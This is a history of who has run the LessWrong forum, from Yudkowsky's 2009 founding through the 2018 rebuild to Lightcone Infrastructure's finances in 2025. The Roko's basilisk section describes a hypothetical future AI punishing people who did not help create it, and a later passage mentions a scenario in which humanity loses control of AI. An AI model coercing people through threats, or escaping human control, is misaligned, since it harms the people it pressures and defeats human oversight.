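# Who has run LessWrong, from Eliezer Yudkowsky to Lightcone Infrastructure

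## Yudkowsky's founding and the first administrators, 2006–2012

LessWrong is an online forum where people write about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, founded it in 2009. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs it today.

One person can own a forum's name and domain while others run its code and servers, control its money, or hold the editorial power to decide what stays up and who may post. In LessWrong's first years, Yudkowsky clearly held the editorial power, and a software company maintained the code and servers. Who owned the domain and who paid for what is much harder to establish.

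The Sequences, the forum's first content, are Yudkowsky's essays on how people reason and where they go wrong, arranged in series to be read in order. Karma is a user's running score. Readers raise or lower it by voting on the user's posts and comments, and the score determines what the user may do on the site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an AI research nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and this section uses that name. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, had no part in the launch because its founders didn't file its paperwork until July 2011. It later became the legal home of the rebuilt site.

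### Out of Overcoming Bias

Before LessWrong, Yudkowsky ran a mailing list called SL4, which began in 2000. According to LessWrong's own history page, he was often annoyed that the people he argued with there could not think in ways he found obvious. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should shift a belief. He then worked on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and returned to teaching. He planned to train people in the reasoning that AI safety research requires until they had a culture that could sustain itself, leaving him free to do the research. The history page was written afterward and may make the plan look neater than it was at the time, but if it is right, Yudkowsky never meant to run a forum indefinitely.

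Yudkowsky's teaching began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human thinking that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started in November 2006. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists 21 contributors from an early snapshot, but Hanson and Yudkowsky became the main authors, with Hanson as chief editor. Yudkowsky posted daily from August 2007 because he guessed that a daily deadline would make him write faster. The blog drew about a quarter of a million pageviews a month.

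By November 2008, both Yudkowsky and Hanson wanted to post less. In *Whither OB?*, Yudkowsky (2008) set out three options for the blog: find perhaps seven good authors to write one post a week each, open a community site where anyone could post and readers voted, or close the blog to new posts and keep the archive online. In support of the community site, he noted that the blog's most popular post ever had come from a reader, Kai Chang, rather than a regular editor. Neither he nor Hanson had time to vet submissions, so readers would have to do the first sorting by voting. He proposed keeping the blog going at a slower pace and starting a community site alongside it.

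In late January 2009 Yudkowsky announced that all posts would appear on a new site, tentatively named "Less Wrong", and that the chief editors would promote the best of them to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the front page. The plan had changed by 26 February, when the beta version opened. Yudkowsky (2009) wrote in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong* that "Robin, Nick, and myself" had revised some of the plans in further discussion, but he did not say how. "Nick" is presumably Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher and an early contributor to Overcoming Bias.

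Only administrators could post during the beta. The site opened to other authors in early March, which is why the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, dates the founding to March while other accounts date it to February.

Hanson kept Overcoming Bias, which became his personal blog. Yudkowsky moved his old posts to the new site and had their old addresses redirect to them. The separation was friendly and at first incomplete. Hanson wrote some of LessWrong's earliest posts, each site showed the other's latest posts in its sidebar, and one reader asked why two sites were necessary.

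### Who built it, who paid, and who owned the name

Trike Apps, then trading as Tricycle Developments, built the original LessWrong site. Its founder, Matt Fallshaw, who trained as an engineer and lives in Melbourne, says on the EA Forum, where he posts as matt, that his company "launched and hosted" the site. Wesley Moore was the programmer. Moore (2009), in *My First New Site is Live*, wrote that he had worked on the project since starting the job in January, turning the source code of Reddit, the link-sharing site, into "a kind of community blogging platform with voting and karma". It was his first project in Python.

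Reddit had already published its code, so the forum did not have to be written from scratch. Trike put its modified version on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where anyone could read it and suggest changes. In *About Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky (2009) invited volunteer Python developers to help, but he also credited Trike with hosting and maintaining the site, so in practice a volunteer's change needed Trike's cooperation before any reader saw it.

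There is no record of whether anyone paid Trike. Moore describes the work as part of his job and mentions no client or fee, and Fallshaw's profile has nothing about payment either. Yudkowsky wrote in *Whither OB?* that the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research center that Bostrom directed, had volunteered funding if the new site needed it. No announcement from the launch gives a sum or confirms that either one paid. Fallshaw may have let his company do the work at a discount or for free because he believed in the cause, but this is a guess based on his joining MIRI's board in 2014.

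The About page described LessWrong as "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University", followed by a disclaimer that neither the institute nor the university necessarily endorsed any views there. It is unclear what FHI did to earn the credit. It may have paid for something, or the credit may have reflected Bostrom's part in the planning. The page had no such line for the Singularity Institute, though that institute was closer to the project through Yudkowsky, who called it his host organization in January 2009. Whatever support it gave him also supported the forum he was writing for and moderating.

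The largest gap is who registered the domain. Lesswrong.com was registered on 10 December 2008, three weeks after *Whither OB?*. Rice takes the date from the public registration record and gives no registrant. Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and Trike are all plausible. LessWrong's *Administration*, a wiki page from 2017 or later, lists the domain's owner as elo, a community administrator of that period, and has question marks for the owners of the site's email and GitHub account. If the people running the site could not fill in the table then, it is doubtful that anybody had written the answers down in 2009.

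The terms for contributors were similarly incomplete. Authors kept the copyright in their posts, while "we" reserved a non-exclusive right to move, archive or reprint them. Yudkowsky did not say which person or organization "we" was.

### Votes, editors and moderators

When Yudkowsky first proposed the community site, several readers warned against relying on votes. One wrote that automated moderation at best removes the worst spammers and trolls, and is still prone to mob rule. Another wanted a "benign dictator" to pick the best posts from a forum. The site Yudkowsky opened had voting, but some people could overrule the votes.

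At the opening in March, users needed 20 karma to publish a post, and newcomers could earn it only through upvotes on their comments. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, added an exception that let an administrator "such as myself or Robin" temporarily grant someone the ability to post. He expected to use it rarely, and said that people who wanted it should ask him by default. He named no other administrators.

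Later the site gained a second area, and the About page, which carries a date of February 2009 but describes this later arrangement, has the rules. Main was for finished essays. Discussion was for topics not yet ready for a full post, or not suited to one. The two areas had different prices and different rewards:

| | Main | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Karma needed to post | 20 | 2 |
| Karma per vote on a post | 10 | 1 |
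| Karma per vote on a comment | 1 | 1 |

Two net upvotes on a Main essay earned as much karma as twenty on comments, which strongly favored people who wrote long pieces that others liked. Users could cast at most four downvotes for each point of karma they had, so someone who had never contributed could not downvote. The software hid comments that scored −3 or lower unless the reader changed a setting.

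Editors "promoted" posts to the front page based on new content, clear argument, good writing, importance and popularity, so votes alone were not enough. Moderators could fix formatting in other people's posts, change tags, delete spam and remove off-topic posts. They could also delete the future comments of someone who kept commenting despite repeated heavy downvotes. The About page does not name the editors or moderators, and it does not explain how a person became a moderator, whether a user could appeal, or what Yudkowsky himself could not do. Moderators did sign the ban announcements in Rice's timeline, but those come from 2014 and 2015, after the period when Yudkowsky was active.

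Yudkowsky argued for using these powers in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an essay he published on the site in April 2009. It opens with the thesis that "Good online communities die primarily by refusing to defend themselves." He describes a gradual decline. Good conversation attracts people to a forum. Then a fool who is articulate enough that the regulars feel they have to answer joins and begins to dominate the threads. The forum becomes a little less enjoyable, so the next newcomers are a little worse. The first to leave are the members with the highest standards, who also have the most other places to go.

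Moderators could stop this early, but Yudkowsky thought they often didn't because deleting things felt like censorship. He thought academics were especially prone to this mistake because universities keep most fools out through admissions, fees and grades, and the people inside forget that these barriers exist. He also suspected that an egalitarian instinct made people reluctant to let any leader gain too much power. In his experience, people alleged moderator abuse more often than it happened, and he thought a community that did have abusive moderators was probably not worth saving.

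The conclusion applied to ordinary LessWrong users as much as to administrators, because the karma system had made them all moderators of a sort. Yudkowsky told users that when a comment looked bad but they hesitated to downvote it for fear of groupthink, the comment really was bad nine times out of ten. This is a reasonable account of how forums decay but an incomplete account of authority, since it gives moderators a reason to act and users no check on them short of leaving.

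Much of Yudkowsky's standing came from his writing rather than from any office he held. He had written the Sequences, and from February 2010 he published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel whose chapters sent readers to the forum. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had found the site through the novel. At its peak the site had more than 15,000 pageviews a day, compared with roughly 8,000 for Overcoming Bias in 2008.

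### The removal of Roko's post

On 23 July 2010 a user named Roko published a post arguing that a future superintelligent AI, otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known it could exist but had not worked to create it. The threat could only influence people who had heard of it, so reading the post was supposed to put the reader at risk. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look.

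Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, took the post down and banned discussion of the subject on LessWrong. The ban lasted five years.

Yudkowsky did not think the argument worked. He held that an AI that already existed would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment, and that this sort of blackmail would require knowledge of the future AI that humans do not have. But Roko had mentioned a person who had nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky did not want other users to start obsessing over it. He also worried that somebody might find a variant that did work. According to a 2015 account by Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, Roko had offered the scenario as a reason not to build such an AI.

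None of the grounds for removal on the About page covered the post, which was neither spam nor off-topic and came from a regular who had written on related ideas before. The argument in *Well-Kept Gardens* doesn't apply either, because that essay is about fools who lower the quality of discussion, and the complaint here was that an idea might hurt people. Yudkowsky was relying on his position as founder. There was a precedent of a kind, since Rice notes that LessWrong opened with a ban on discussing the Singularity Institute and "friendly AI", presumably so that the site could first establish itself as a place for discussing reasoning.

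Critics usually say that the ban defeated its own purpose. People who would never have read the post heard that LessWrong had forbidden it, and in 2014 the journalist David Auerbach presented it in *Slate* as "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Outsiders also took the ban as a sign that the forum's members believed in the basilisk, though Gwern, a prominent pseudonymous user, objected that only a few of them took it very seriously. The critics seem right about the publicity, but nobody can now tell whether the ban achieved its more modest aim of sparing users distress in the first weeks.

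Yudkowsky responded on Reddit in August 2014. He conceded that shouting at Roko had been foolish and that he should have made clear he did not believe the argument. But he maintained that someone who thinks they have found an idea that harms the people who hear it should not post it on the public internet, whether or not the idea is correct. LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's argument lasted until 2015.

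## Decline and the handover to a new team, 2013–2018

LessWrong had its busiest month in April 2012. By mid-2016 it had lost about 70 percent of that traffic and most of its best-known writers, and some remaining users wanted to close it. A new team rebuilt the site in 2017 and took over the lesswrong.com address in March 2018.

### How far it fell

Rice, in *LessWrong analytics post*, published the site's daily Google Analytics counts from the opening in 2009 to January 2017. Added up by month, they show 971,000 pageviews in April 2012, or about 32,000 a day, so "more than 15,000" a day considerably understates the peak. The same month in later years shows the decline:

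| Month | Pageviews |
|---|---|
| April 2012 | 971,000 |
| April 2013 | 796,000 |
| April 2014 | 582,000 |
| April 2015 | 562,000 |
| April 2016 | 364,000 |

Page views were lowest in June 2016, at 284,000. Visits began falling later and fell less steeply, from 339,000 in January 2013 to 142,000 in June 2016. Visitors opened an average of about three pages per visit in April 2012 and two in June 2016. Regulars, who read thread after thread, were probably leaving faster than people who came from a search engine for a single essay.

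Participation fell too. *The Decline of Discussion* (2014) found that the number of posts in the Discussion area that earned any karma had been falling since 2011. The average karma per post had stayed about the same, so the site was getting fewer posts, and they were no better. The steepest drop came later. *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), by an analyst on the new LessWrong team, calls it "The Great Decline of 2015-2017". Around the start of that period, a user noticed that only seven people had earned more than 100 karma in the previous 30 days.

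Most of LessWrong's writers had moved elsewhere. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had been one of the forum's most popular authors under the name Yvain, opened his blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013. Around the same time, according to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky made fiction his main occupation. Others went to Tumblr, Facebook or personal blogs. A 2016 survey of the community found that Slate Star Codex was its largest gathering place, with LessWrong still slightly ahead of Tumblr.

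### Competing explanations

Alexander gave his explanation in a 2017 Reddit comment. He said Yudkowsky had written about decision theory, metaphysics and self-help as if they were parts of one philosophy. When other people took up these subjects separately, a reader who cared about one had little reason to read the rest. Alexander also thought Yudkowsky could write about strange ideas without sounding like a crank, unlike most of his successors.

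Alexander thought vague rules made this worse. The norm against discussing politics was unclear and weakly enforced. People were unsure what deserved to go in Main, the area for finished essays, so nearly everything ended up in Discussion. LessWrong then got a reputation as a bad place to post. Respected writers stayed away while newcomers who had not heard this kept posting, which reinforced the reputation. Alexander expected revival projects to fail because they tried to break this cycle of bad reputation and ignored what had caused it.

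A commenter called Alexandros put more weight on ownership. He wrote in late 2016 that Yudkowsky had set the forum's culture and left, but as far as anyone knew still owned the site and could veto changes. Alexandros could not tell whether the three logos at the top of the page belonged to the owners, and he did not know who the moderators were. He also complained about the old code, the ban on politics (which he said was why the site had lost Alexander), and the lasting association with Roko's basilisk.

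Oliver Habryka, who led the rebuilding, thought any online forum should be expected to decline. He asked, "why should it have succeeded?" He thought most of the problems could have been fixed years earlier, but nobody had the motivation, mandate and resources all at once. People also kept waiting for each other to act. Habryka himself lost months because he vaguely hoped that Arbital, a new site for explanations and discussion, would solve the problem.

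Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, suggested in 2015 that the forum had partly served its purpose. MIRI had money and publicity by then, so Yudkowsky could do research instead of writing to attract support. There may also have been a limited amount to say about rationality.

Neither unclear ownership nor the missing mandate can have started the decline, because both dated from 2009 and the site still grew for three years. They better explain why nobody stopped a slow decline that everyone could see. Yudkowsky's departure fits the early years somewhat better, and the traffic data give this explanation some support, since pageviews rose for several weeks in early 2015, as he finished his Harry Potter novel, and then fell again. But posts in Discussion began to drop in 2011, before either he or Alexander had moved on, so his departure cannot fully explain the decline.

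### Eugine Nier and the broken voting system

In June 2014 users began to discuss harassment in which someone downvoted another person's contributions in bulk. On 3 July the moderator Kaj Sotala banned the user Eugine Nier for it. According to Alexander, Nier was on the far right and targeted people who disliked his politics.

The *Timeline of the rationality community* records that Nier had apparently returned as Azathoth123 by December 2014, despite the ban. A year later another moderator banned a user called VoiceOfRa for retaliatory downvoting.

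A former moderator explained in late 2016 why bans achieved so little. Moderators could delete a comment or ban an account, but they could not reverse the account's past votes. Karma limited how many downvotes a user could cast, so an abuser first had to earn some. Nier got his from sockpuppets, which are extra accounts run by one person. Some never commented and only upvoted the others, which then used the karma to downvote. Moderators had no way to find the silent accounts, and replacing a banned account took about ten seconds.

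The former moderator wanted an anonymized copy of the voting records to search for suspicious patterns. Trike Apps, which still maintained the site, was reluctant to give direct access to the database, citing privacy. Users said that Trike had donated its programmers' time, so the moderators could not insist. The former moderator later regretted never asking Yudkowsky who would decide when the moderators and Trike disagreed.

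On 1 December 2016 Graves announced that downvoting was temporarily disabled for everyone. This stopped the harassment by removing half of the voting system. Traffic had been falling for two years before anyone publicly discussed Nier's voting, so he did not cause the decline. But the case supports Habryka's view, because the fixes were fairly ordinary and nobody with access to the code made them for more than two years.

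### How Graves became "benevolent dictator"

Graves had tried to force a decision in late 2015. He spoke to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, and to Trike's founder, Matt Fallshaw, and reported that both were willing to make changes and pay for them. He had also found a developer. He then asked the community to choose whether to make LessWrong work properly as a source of community news, an introduction for newcomers and a way to organize meetups, or to close it to new posts and comments and keep it as an archive. Graves leaned heavily toward the archive, but neither option was carried out in the following year.

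In November 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, argued for the opposite course in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. She believed that the world's survival depended on solving very hard problems, including AI safety, and that this small community had a real chance of helping. To do so, its members had to build on each other's thinking. They needed a single conversation in which people could assume that everyone had read certain posts, and in which others would point it out if an author ignored a good counterargument. LessWrong had once provided this. In 2016 the community was still producing good writing, but it had no single place where a well-received post would reliably get a reply.

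Some readers doubted the premise. One suspected in-group bias in a group telling itself to read mainly its own members. Another said the best articles already reached everyone through blogs and social media. The reply was that ideas did spread, but nobody could be sure who had read them, and critics had no way to make an author respond. The distinction seems fair, but it supports having some shared forum, not LessWrong in particular.

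Alexandros replied to Salamon that any revival needed a "benevolent dictator for life", open-source programmers' half-joking title for a project founder who has the final say. Salamon nominated Graves. He already had technical administrator powers, but she suspected that he was deferring to people who spent little time on the site. She wanted him to have authority over community norms, site changes and fundraising.

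About ten users supported her in the thread. A few wanted to consider other candidates, and one found "for life" weird. Graves did not accept immediately, because he wanted to give people time to suggest somebody else.

One user asked who had the power to appoint Graves, and suggested giving him the domain name as proof of his authority. Salamon offered to talk to the people who could make the appointment, and named Soares, Yudkowsky, MIRI and Fallshaw. No public record shows that any of the four formally agreed. In September 2017 Habryka wrote that Graves had been "somewhat unanimously declared" dictator and that various stakeholders were on board, but he did not name them.

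LessWrong's administration page calls Graves "benevolent dictator and codebase owner". It lists MIRI as the source of financial support, Trike as the host, and Yudkowsky as "Departed Spiritual leader". It also lists the domain under elo's name. If that is correct, Graves never received the domain, the one asset that would have settled who ran the site. His authority came from a comment thread and some private conversations, which was enough because nobody with a better claim objected.

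### Habryka's team and its money

Graves later admitted that he had lacked some of the skills for the job and had never made it his top priority. He wrote in his announcement of the new site, *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), that Habryka had joined earlier that year and had done "the lion's share" of the work since.

The temporary address, lesserwrong.com, was registered on 30 May 2017, and a closed test began there in June. By then, according to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017), Habryka and Ben Pace were working on the project full-time and effectively running it together. Graves gave part-time support and oversight from MIRI. Pace was also working out what norms the moderators should enforce. Raymond Arnold did web development part-time and built moderation tools. Eric Rogstad helped Habryka with the architecture and infrastructure at the start, and Harmanas Chopra helped build the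 karma system and interview users.

The project's first funding was $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, and $10,000 from Rogstad. The money was for salaries and maintenance, and CFAR served as the project's legal home. This was a small budget for a team with two full-time members, but the old site had never had a full-time team.

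The team also replaced the old Reddit code. Habryka said that adding link posts to the old site had taken three weeks of permissions and a new contractor, and that he could now build such a feature in an afternoon.

### The September 2017 plan

Habryka published his plan on 15 September, five days before the site opened to the public. It named three bottlenecks.

The first problem was that the community could not build on its own ideas. Good discussions on Facebook were forgotten within a week, and Habryka compared the community to a field of physics with no journals and only one textbook, which was ten years old. The new site therefore prominently featured a core library of Yudkowsky's and Alexander's collected essays and the Harry Potter novel. It also let any user arrange posts into new sequences.

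The second bottleneck was the amount of weak writing that readers had to get through. Habryka wanted beginners to keep posting, since he thought people learn by having bad ideas and hearing why they are bad, but he wanted fewer people to see the results. A new post would at first appear only on its author's page and to the author's subscribers. The author, with enough karma, could then promote it to the frontpage, as could a moderator or another high-karma user who liked it. The frontpage ranked posts by karma and age. Moderators would also pick about three posts a week that they thought everyone should read.

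The third was moderation, which Habryka wanted to make pleasant for the moderators and informative for the people they corrected. The new tools would let moderators cancel a user's past and future votes, an ability they had needed against Nier.

Votes changed as well. On the old site one person's vote counted as much as another's. On the new one a vote's weight was the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma:

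weight = log₅(karma)

A vote was worth 2 points from a user with 25 karma, 3 from a user with 125, and 4 from a user with 625. Each additional point required five times as much karma, so veterans had more influence than newcomers but not overwhelmingly more. Below 5 karma the formula gives less than 1, and Habryka did not say how the site would treat those users. His reason for the change was that people who regularly produce insights are better at recognizing them in others.

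The weak point in this argument is that karma also rewards people who simply post a lot. A reader of the June plan raised this and proposed a different formula:

K = (U − 3D) × P^0.3 / R

Here U and D are a user's total upvotes and downvotes, P is the number of posts and comments, and R is how often people have read them. Dividing by R turns the votes into something like an approval rate. The exponent gives output a small weight, so ten times as many contributions only double the score. Another reader objected that people stop upvoting a post once its score is high, so the formula would penalize popular work. A third thought that rewarding quantity was useful because it made new sockpuppets harder to build up after a ban.

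The team's own idea in June had been "Eigenkarma", in which a user's standing depends on how much trusted users upvote them. The definition is circular, but linear algebra can solve it. Google's PageRank similarly ranks a web page by the rank of the pages that link to it. Habryka was still experimenting with Eigenkarma in September, and the site opened with the simple logarithm.

### The vote on lesswrong.com

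The team had promised to let established users decide whether the new site should replace the old one. Everyone who had at least 1,000 karma in mid-September 2017 could vote. The vote came in March 2018, when *Leaving beta* (2018) asked them whether to move the new site to lesswrong.com. *Leaving beta* said the move would not happen if more than half of the votes were against it.

The other option on the ballot was to archive LessWrong. Users could not vote to keep the old site running because nobody was offering to maintain it. In the replies to *Leaving beta*, one user wanted the team to fix the comment editor before migrating, found no option for that, and left both boxes empty. An organizer of the San Francisco meetup, which got most of its newcomers through lesswrong.com, worried that the new meetup pages had barely been tested. The team added a plain-text editor and basic meetup listings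 around the time of the vote. Voting closed after about a week, and at least one user who had meant to vote missed it.

*LW Migration Announcement* (2018) reports that of 376 eligible users, 102 voted to migrate and 15 to archive, which is 87 percent in favor on a turnout of 31 percent. The margin shows that the veterans who voted preferred the new site to no site. It is weaker evidence of how they would have compared the new site with a well-maintained version of the old one.

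The move took place on 22 March 2018. Trike took a final copy of the database for the new team at 6 p.m. Pacific time, and an hour later lesswrong.com began to point to the team's server instead of Trike's. The team added users' old karma to the karma they had earned on the new site, and warned that it might have to adjust the weight of votes as a result.

### Whether people came back

Posting recovered much better than commenting. *Data Analysis of LW* reports that by May 2019, about three-quarters as many people were posting each month as in the old site's better years. More new users were voting and reading while logged in than ever before. The median post was about 1,000 words, twice the old figure.

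Commenting stayed far below its old level. Said Achmiz, who helped build an alternative interface to the site, graphed the site's whole history in *History of LessWrong* (2018). A member of the team agreed that the relaunch had made relatively little difference to the number of comments. One longtime user recalled days with hundreds of comments, when he had written his own software to keep up. The typical user now visited on two or three days a month, down from four or five before 2014. The team's analyst suspected that people had once used LessWrong partly as a social network, and that Facebook and similar sites had taken over that role.

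The site was also not growing. New users arrived about as fast as others left, and most measures in 2019 were close to their levels soon after the launch.

Alexander's prediction that a revival would fail was wrong, at least for posting. The number of people posting began to rise in September and October 2017, when the new site opened with a paid team and a clear mandate. It is harder to say whether Habryka's explanation was right, because Yudkowsky also began publishing a new book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, on the site on 28 October. He did so because the team had asked him for something that would draw readers in.

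## From a website team to Lightcone Infrastructure, 2018–2026

In March 2018 Habryka's team ran one website. By 2026 it also ran a research forum, a conference campus with a $20 million mortgage, and a platform that other people used to give away money. Habryka stayed in charge throughout, but the campus left the organization heavily dependent on Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-creator of Skype, who is both its lender and one of its main donors.

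### The AI Alignment Forum

The first addition was a sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, which publishes technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. Raymond Arnold announced a beta version in July 2018. The forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site that MIRI had run for mathematical work on how an ideal AI would reason.

Only members can post directly on the Alignment Forum. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, a larger, more general forum where any user can comment. Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope to have their posts promoted to the Alignment Forum. According to EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, the people who rebuilt LessWrong also built the Alignment Forum. They still run it, so they have the final say on who becomes a member.

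The team wanted to make the field learnable from public writing. By its estimate, a newcomer in 2017 needed more than 200 hours to get anywhere with the available material, if it was possible at all, because a few researchers shared so much of what they knew in conversation. By 2020 it thought 20 to 30 hours of reading was enough. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that year that the forum had raised the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 on a scale of 10.

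### Leaving CFAR

CFAR had been the project's legal home since 2017. On 1 October 2021 Habryka announced that the team would be called Lightcone Infrastructure. LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021) gives the team's mission as building infrastructure for people who are helping humanity's long-term future. A forum was now one of several projects that might serve that mission.

Lightcone took its new name before it was fully independent legally. CFAR remained its umbrella organization for a time, and the two were still not fully separate when they bought property in 2022. Lightcone is now its own 501(c)(3) nonprofit, which makes donations to it tax-deductible in the US. A critic who went through the tax filings reported that CFAR had listed the campus as its own for 2022, 2023 and 2024, although Lightcone ran it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on CFAR's board, has said that some ties remain.

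Mowshowitz names Habryka and Rafe Kennedy as Lightcone's leaders. A nonprofit's board has legal authority over its executives, but Habryka tends to describe Lightcone's largest decisions, including whether it continues to exist, as ones he will make himself.

At the end of 2024 the core staff was about six people, whose salaries totaled $1.4 million a year, or roughly $230,000 each. Habryka's policy was to pay about 70 percent of what someone could earn in industry. He hires generalists and moves them between projects. Arnold, for example, had joined as a part-time web developer, but in October 2023 he was advertising for someone to manage events at the campus. Habryka guessed that about 65 percent of the generalists' time in 2025 would go to LessWrong, and warned that this could change drastically.

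### Offices and a hotel

Lightcone's first physical project was shared office space in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. In March 2023, when it already had a larger project to manage, it announced that it was closing the offices.

Throughout 2022, according to a later court filing, CFAR talked with the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, about buying the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley. The purchase closed on about 4 November, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company that Tallinn owns, lent $20 million, of which $16.5 million was for the hotel and $3.5 million for repairs and renovation.

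Habryka later put the total cost of the work higher, at $7 million to $8 million, including $1.2 million for a neighboring property. In one year of the renovation, Lightcone spent $6.25 million on the campus, $2.25 million on its offices and housing, and $1.2 million on LessWrong, which was about an eighth of the three combined. Lightcone recovered roughly half of the campus spending through the property's increased value, but the website had still become a small part of its owner's budget.

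*The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* (2023) offered the finished site, seven buildings with about 30,000 square feet of space, to outside groups. For organizations it knew, Lightcone used an unusual pricing rule. The group estimated the most it would pay, W, and Lightcone estimated what hosting the event would cost it, C. The price was halfway between:

price = (W + C) / 2

A group willing to pay $60,000 for an event that cost Lightcone $30,000 would be charged $45,000. On average, organizers said they would pay up to about twice Lightcone's cost, so they paid one and a half times the cost and gained as much as Lightcone did. The rule depends on honest answers, since a group that understates what it is willing to pay is charged less.

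Through Lighthaven, Lightcone also changed what people read on LessWrong by recruiting writers, without using its powers as moderator. In November 2025 it brought 41 writers there for Inkhaven, a residency in which each had to publish a post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's, and made up 11 of the top 20. Some of that karma may have come from residents reading one another's posts.

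### Building websites for other people

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve very quickly and humanity may lose control of them. Lightcone designed and built the scenario's website, which drew about 5 million users and 10 million page views that year. The US vice president read the scenario.

Habryka credited Lightcone with around 30 percent of the project's impact, while the AI Futures Project's own estimates were closer to 15 percent. Lightcone received about $100,000 for the work, which did not cover its staff time. Habryka thought the scenario's timelines were too short and its happier ending was hilariously over-optimistic, but he considered a concrete story about the future better than none.

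Yudkowsky's institute also hired Lightcone to make the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. That October, Lightcone spent one week building a site for *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the Democratic Party to moderate its positions. This was closer to party politics than anything LessWrong had done. Habryka said that Lightcone had charged the market rate and written none of the content, which mattered because US law restricts political activity by charities. The report's team added that hiring Lightcone did not mean endorsing its views.

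### LessWrong in 2025

LessWrong had 4.2 million users and 22 million page views in 2025, according to Google Analytics. That is about 1.8 million views a month, compared with 971,000 in the old site's busiest month, April 2012. Users nearly doubled from the previous year, and views rose by about 65 percent. Habryka warned that AI agents now visit websites in large numbers, and thought the figures overstated the increase by about a factor of two.

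The team spent about eight staff months rewriting the site's code, a decision that divided Habryka's staff. It also gave the front page a feed that picks posts and comments for each reader, because there were too many comments for a plain list of recent ones to be useful. Habryka was not satisfied with the feed, which showed too many old posts. Lightcone Infrastructure told donors that the team had run an annual review since 2019 to identify the best writing on its two forums. A paid staff thus controls the software that shapes what readers see, whereas the first LessWrong relied on Trike's goodwill.

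Advertising can't easily fund that staff. Habryka calculated that 20 million views at about $2 per thousand would bring in $40,000 a year, while LessWrong cost more than $1 million.

### The funders

Much of the early money came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose recommenders evaluate applications and advise wealthy donors, mainly Tallinn, on where to give. According to the EA Forum, LessWrong and Lightcone had received more than $2.3 million this way by July 2022.

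Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, was another large supporter. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years. $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" to end its support for everything else Lightcone did.

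Then funding for the forum stopped too. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the grants, said that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, had decided to stop funding this broad area before Open Philanthropy reached its own decision about Lightcone. Habryka attributes the loss to the funders' political and reputational worries, and says staff there still consider Lightcone good value for money. Rose's account supports Habryka's claim about the staff's opinion more than his claim about the foundation's motives.

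FTX's foundation and trading company made several payments to CFAR between March and October 2022. After FTX went bankrupt, the people recovering money for its creditors sued to get the payments back. They alleged that CFAR and Lightcone had not responded to their repeated attempts at contact.

Lightcone eventually settled, with $1.7 million in help from Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, which works with him on his philanthropy. The help was partly an advance on future gifts. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF's recommenders advise him to give Lightcone until the withheld amounts total $1.29 million. The arrangement also halved the match SFF had agreed to provide for the 2026 fundraiser, from 25 cents to 12.5 cents for every dollar others donated, up to a limit.

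Tallinn also holds the $20 million mortgage on Lighthaven. Interest is about $1 million a year, or 5 percent, and a deed of trust gives his company a claim on the property if Lightcone fails to repay. When someone asked whether the FTX case put Lighthaven at risk, Habryka answered that a Tallinn company owned all of the equity, so there was little to take. He presumably meant that the debt was about as large as the property's value, since he used the mortgage amount as his estimate of that value.

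A skeptic on another forum found it suspicious that donations to Lightcone partly go toward paying interest to a billionaire who is himself a donor. But a bank would also have charged interest, and would have been less likely to let Lightcone postpone its 2024 payment by a year.

Tallinn's influence over SFF money has limits too. Habryka says about half of the recommenders have had to recuse themselves from Lightcone's applications, often because they are friends with the staff. Tallinn is not known to have used his position to affect what LessWrong publishes. If he wanted to, the loan would give him more leverage than his donations.

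### Close to closing

Lighthaven spent $3.6 million in 2025, including that year's interest, and earned $3.2 million. Donations covered the difference, along with nearly everything else Lightcone did:

| What donations paid for in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's shortfall | $0.4 million |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Interest deferred from 2024 | $1.0 million |
| Total | $3.1 million |

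The campus was therefore fairly close to supporting itself. Its costs included about $300,000 of property tax. Lightcone had applied for an exemption, and a refund would have brought the campus nearly to break-even. The deferred interest was a one-time cost, but it brought Lightcone's payments to Tallinn's company to about $2 million in a single year.

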